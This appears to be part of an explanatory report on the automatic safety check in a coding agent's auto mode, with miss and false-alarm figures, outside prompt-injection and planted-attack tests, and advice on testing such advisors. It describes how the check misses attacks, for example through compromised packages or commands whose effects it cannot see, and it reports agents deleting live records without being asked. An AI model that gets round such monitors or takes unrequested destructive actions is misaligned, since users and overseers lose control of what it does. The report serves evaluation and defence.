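| Stage | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and review | 0.4% | 17% |

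The review removed about 95% of the false alarms, but misses more than doubled. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

Anthropic later examined how auto mode performed in real use, based on sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

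Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the check, and Apollo kept others secret for a second test. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the secret attacks are stronger evidence, because Anthropic couldn't tailor its changes to them. On those, the improved check caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

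In a separate test of prompt injection, Trajectory Labs, another outside company, ran 720 attacks against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that auto mode's check stops such attacks, because an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode.

### Objections to auto mode

Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and chose what to measure and publish. The outside companies' tests partly address this concern, although Anthropic commissioned at least one of them and reported the results itself. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent test, using 102 tasks in which the user asks a coding agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

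With auto mode's rules, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced the built-in check with their own, which first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and examines what changed. With this check, 6.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and false alarms on the safe twins fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. Both checks used the same OpenAI model, so the comparison tests auto mode's rules and the information it sees, but not the exact product Anthropic sells.

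This result shows a drawback of hiding file contents from the check. The command "make clean" might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on instructions in a separate file. A check that sees only the command can't tell which it will delete. Running the command in an isolated copy first solves this problem only if the copy prevents outside effects, because no one can take back a password once it has been sent.

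Another objection is that Anthropic did not randomly assign people to auto mode or manual approval. Programmers may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and the safety system may have flagged the two kinds of session at different rates. Suppose each group had 10,000 sessions, 60 of which involved serious harm. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%. Auto mode would look much safer, although serious harm was equally common in both groups.

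Anthropic reports that auto mode did better at every severity level it tested, but the same selection problem could affect every level. The study of 1,053 testers avoids this problem by comparing people and the check on the same commands, and the check did far better than the people. Together, these results make it likely that auto mode helps people who approve nearly everything, but the 2.4% and 6.3% figures don't show by how much. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews each action.

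Auto mode also takes control away from users, who no longer see most actions before they happen. They can keep some control by writing rules that forbid an action or require the system to always ask first. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, these rules take effect before the check runs. Users can also return to manual approval. These options mainly help people who know which actions worry them. As with the emails that Microsoft's agent clears, nobody reviews an action that the check wrongly allows.

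Finally, a shared check can make the same mistake for everyone. In a blog post on the day auto mode launched, software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that its default rules let the agent install software packages that a project already lists, so they would not stop an attack through a compromised package. Instead of a check by an AI model, which may not always give the same answer, Willison prefers a sandbox that sets fixed limits on the files and network connections an agent can use.

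One reply is that Anthropic can correct a shared mistake for everyone at once, as it did after Apollo's first test, but can't retrain every user. Manual approval doesn't guarantee varied judgment either, since most of the testers approved the dangerous command they saw. A sandbox is still needed to limit the damage when the check is wrong. At launch, *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

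### What to say when the advisor finds nothing wrong

An advisor that finds no sign of danger and reports "safe" claims more than most checks can support. Wording such as "No known signs of fraud; sender not verified" shows the user what the advisor looked for and what it couldn't establish. It also gives someone about to send money a reason to contact the sender another way.

No experiment described here compared these two wordings, so the advantage of the longer one is a prediction. Even the longer wording may not be enough. Many people took Chrome's padlock to mean more than an encrypted connection, and people might similarly read "no known signs of fraud" as "safe". ChatGPT's uncertain answers about two false headlines made people more likely to believe the headlines.

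Users would also learn to ignore "sender not verified" if it appeared on every message. The advisor should therefore say "sender verified" when it has confirmed who sent the message, so that users can tell verified messages from unverified ones.

Researchers could compare the wordings by randomly assigning each person to one and showing them both genuine messages and scams that the advisor had wrongly cleared. They would count how many people fell for the scams and how many rejected genuine messages. If 46% of people accepted a wrong clearance, as in Bono's trial, detecting a drop to 36% would take about 375 people per wording, with each person seeing one wrongly cleared scam.

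### Testing an advisor before release

A test should include false alarms and missed threats that the researchers know about in advance. A good way to test for false alarms is to pair a threat with a safe message that looks almost identical. For example, a scam advisor could judge two delivery texts with the same wording, one linking to the real courier and the other to a fake site. If it warns about both, it is reacting to the wording and missing the difference between the links. For missed threats, researchers should use the advisor's own mistakes where possible, since invented ones may be easier for people to spot.

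Researchers should then compare how well the person and the AI perform together with how well each performs alone. Two of the cognitive forcing experiments show why both comparisons are necessary.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* | 36% correct | 50% correct | 46% correct |
| Finding the main carbohydrate in *To Trust or to Think*, with forcing | 42% correct | 75% correct | 57% correct |

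In both experiments, the AI improved people's answers, but the AI alone would have done better. Comparing only people with and without advice would not have shown this. On the logic questions, people would have scored 62% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it, so they had useful knowledge that the AI lacked. For a safety advisor, the comparison should weight each error by the harm it causes, since a stolen account is worse than a deleted newsletter.

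The test should last for weeks, so that researchers can repeat the planted errors at intervals and see whether people catch fewer of them over time. People spent about 15 minutes on the carbohydrate task and 30 to 40 minutes on the conversations with a manipulative chatbot, which is too short to show how they respond once the warnings are familiar. Researchers should also record how many people switch the advisor off or write broad rules to avoid its prompts.

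Finally, the test needs an attacker who sees each verdict, revises the attack and tries again, with a fixed number of attempts so that researchers can compare results. The attacker should also be free to coach the user. Neither set of tasks used by Wu and colleagues included an attacker who adapted to the verdicts, and Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against an older Claude model that was not in the reported results.

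A perfect test score is strong evidence of a low miss rate only if the test is large. If an advisor stops all of *n* independent attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A developer would therefore need about 300 different attacks to support a claim that the advisor misses fewer than 1%. Repeating the same attack adds much less information. Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and even if an advisor stopped 72 independent attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 4%.

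Test participants may behave differently when their own money or files are at risk. A developer can address this by releasing the advisor gradually and randomly assigning volunteers to the new system or the old one. Counting serious harms per completed task across all sessions, not just flagged ones, would avoid the selection problem in Anthropic's comparison.
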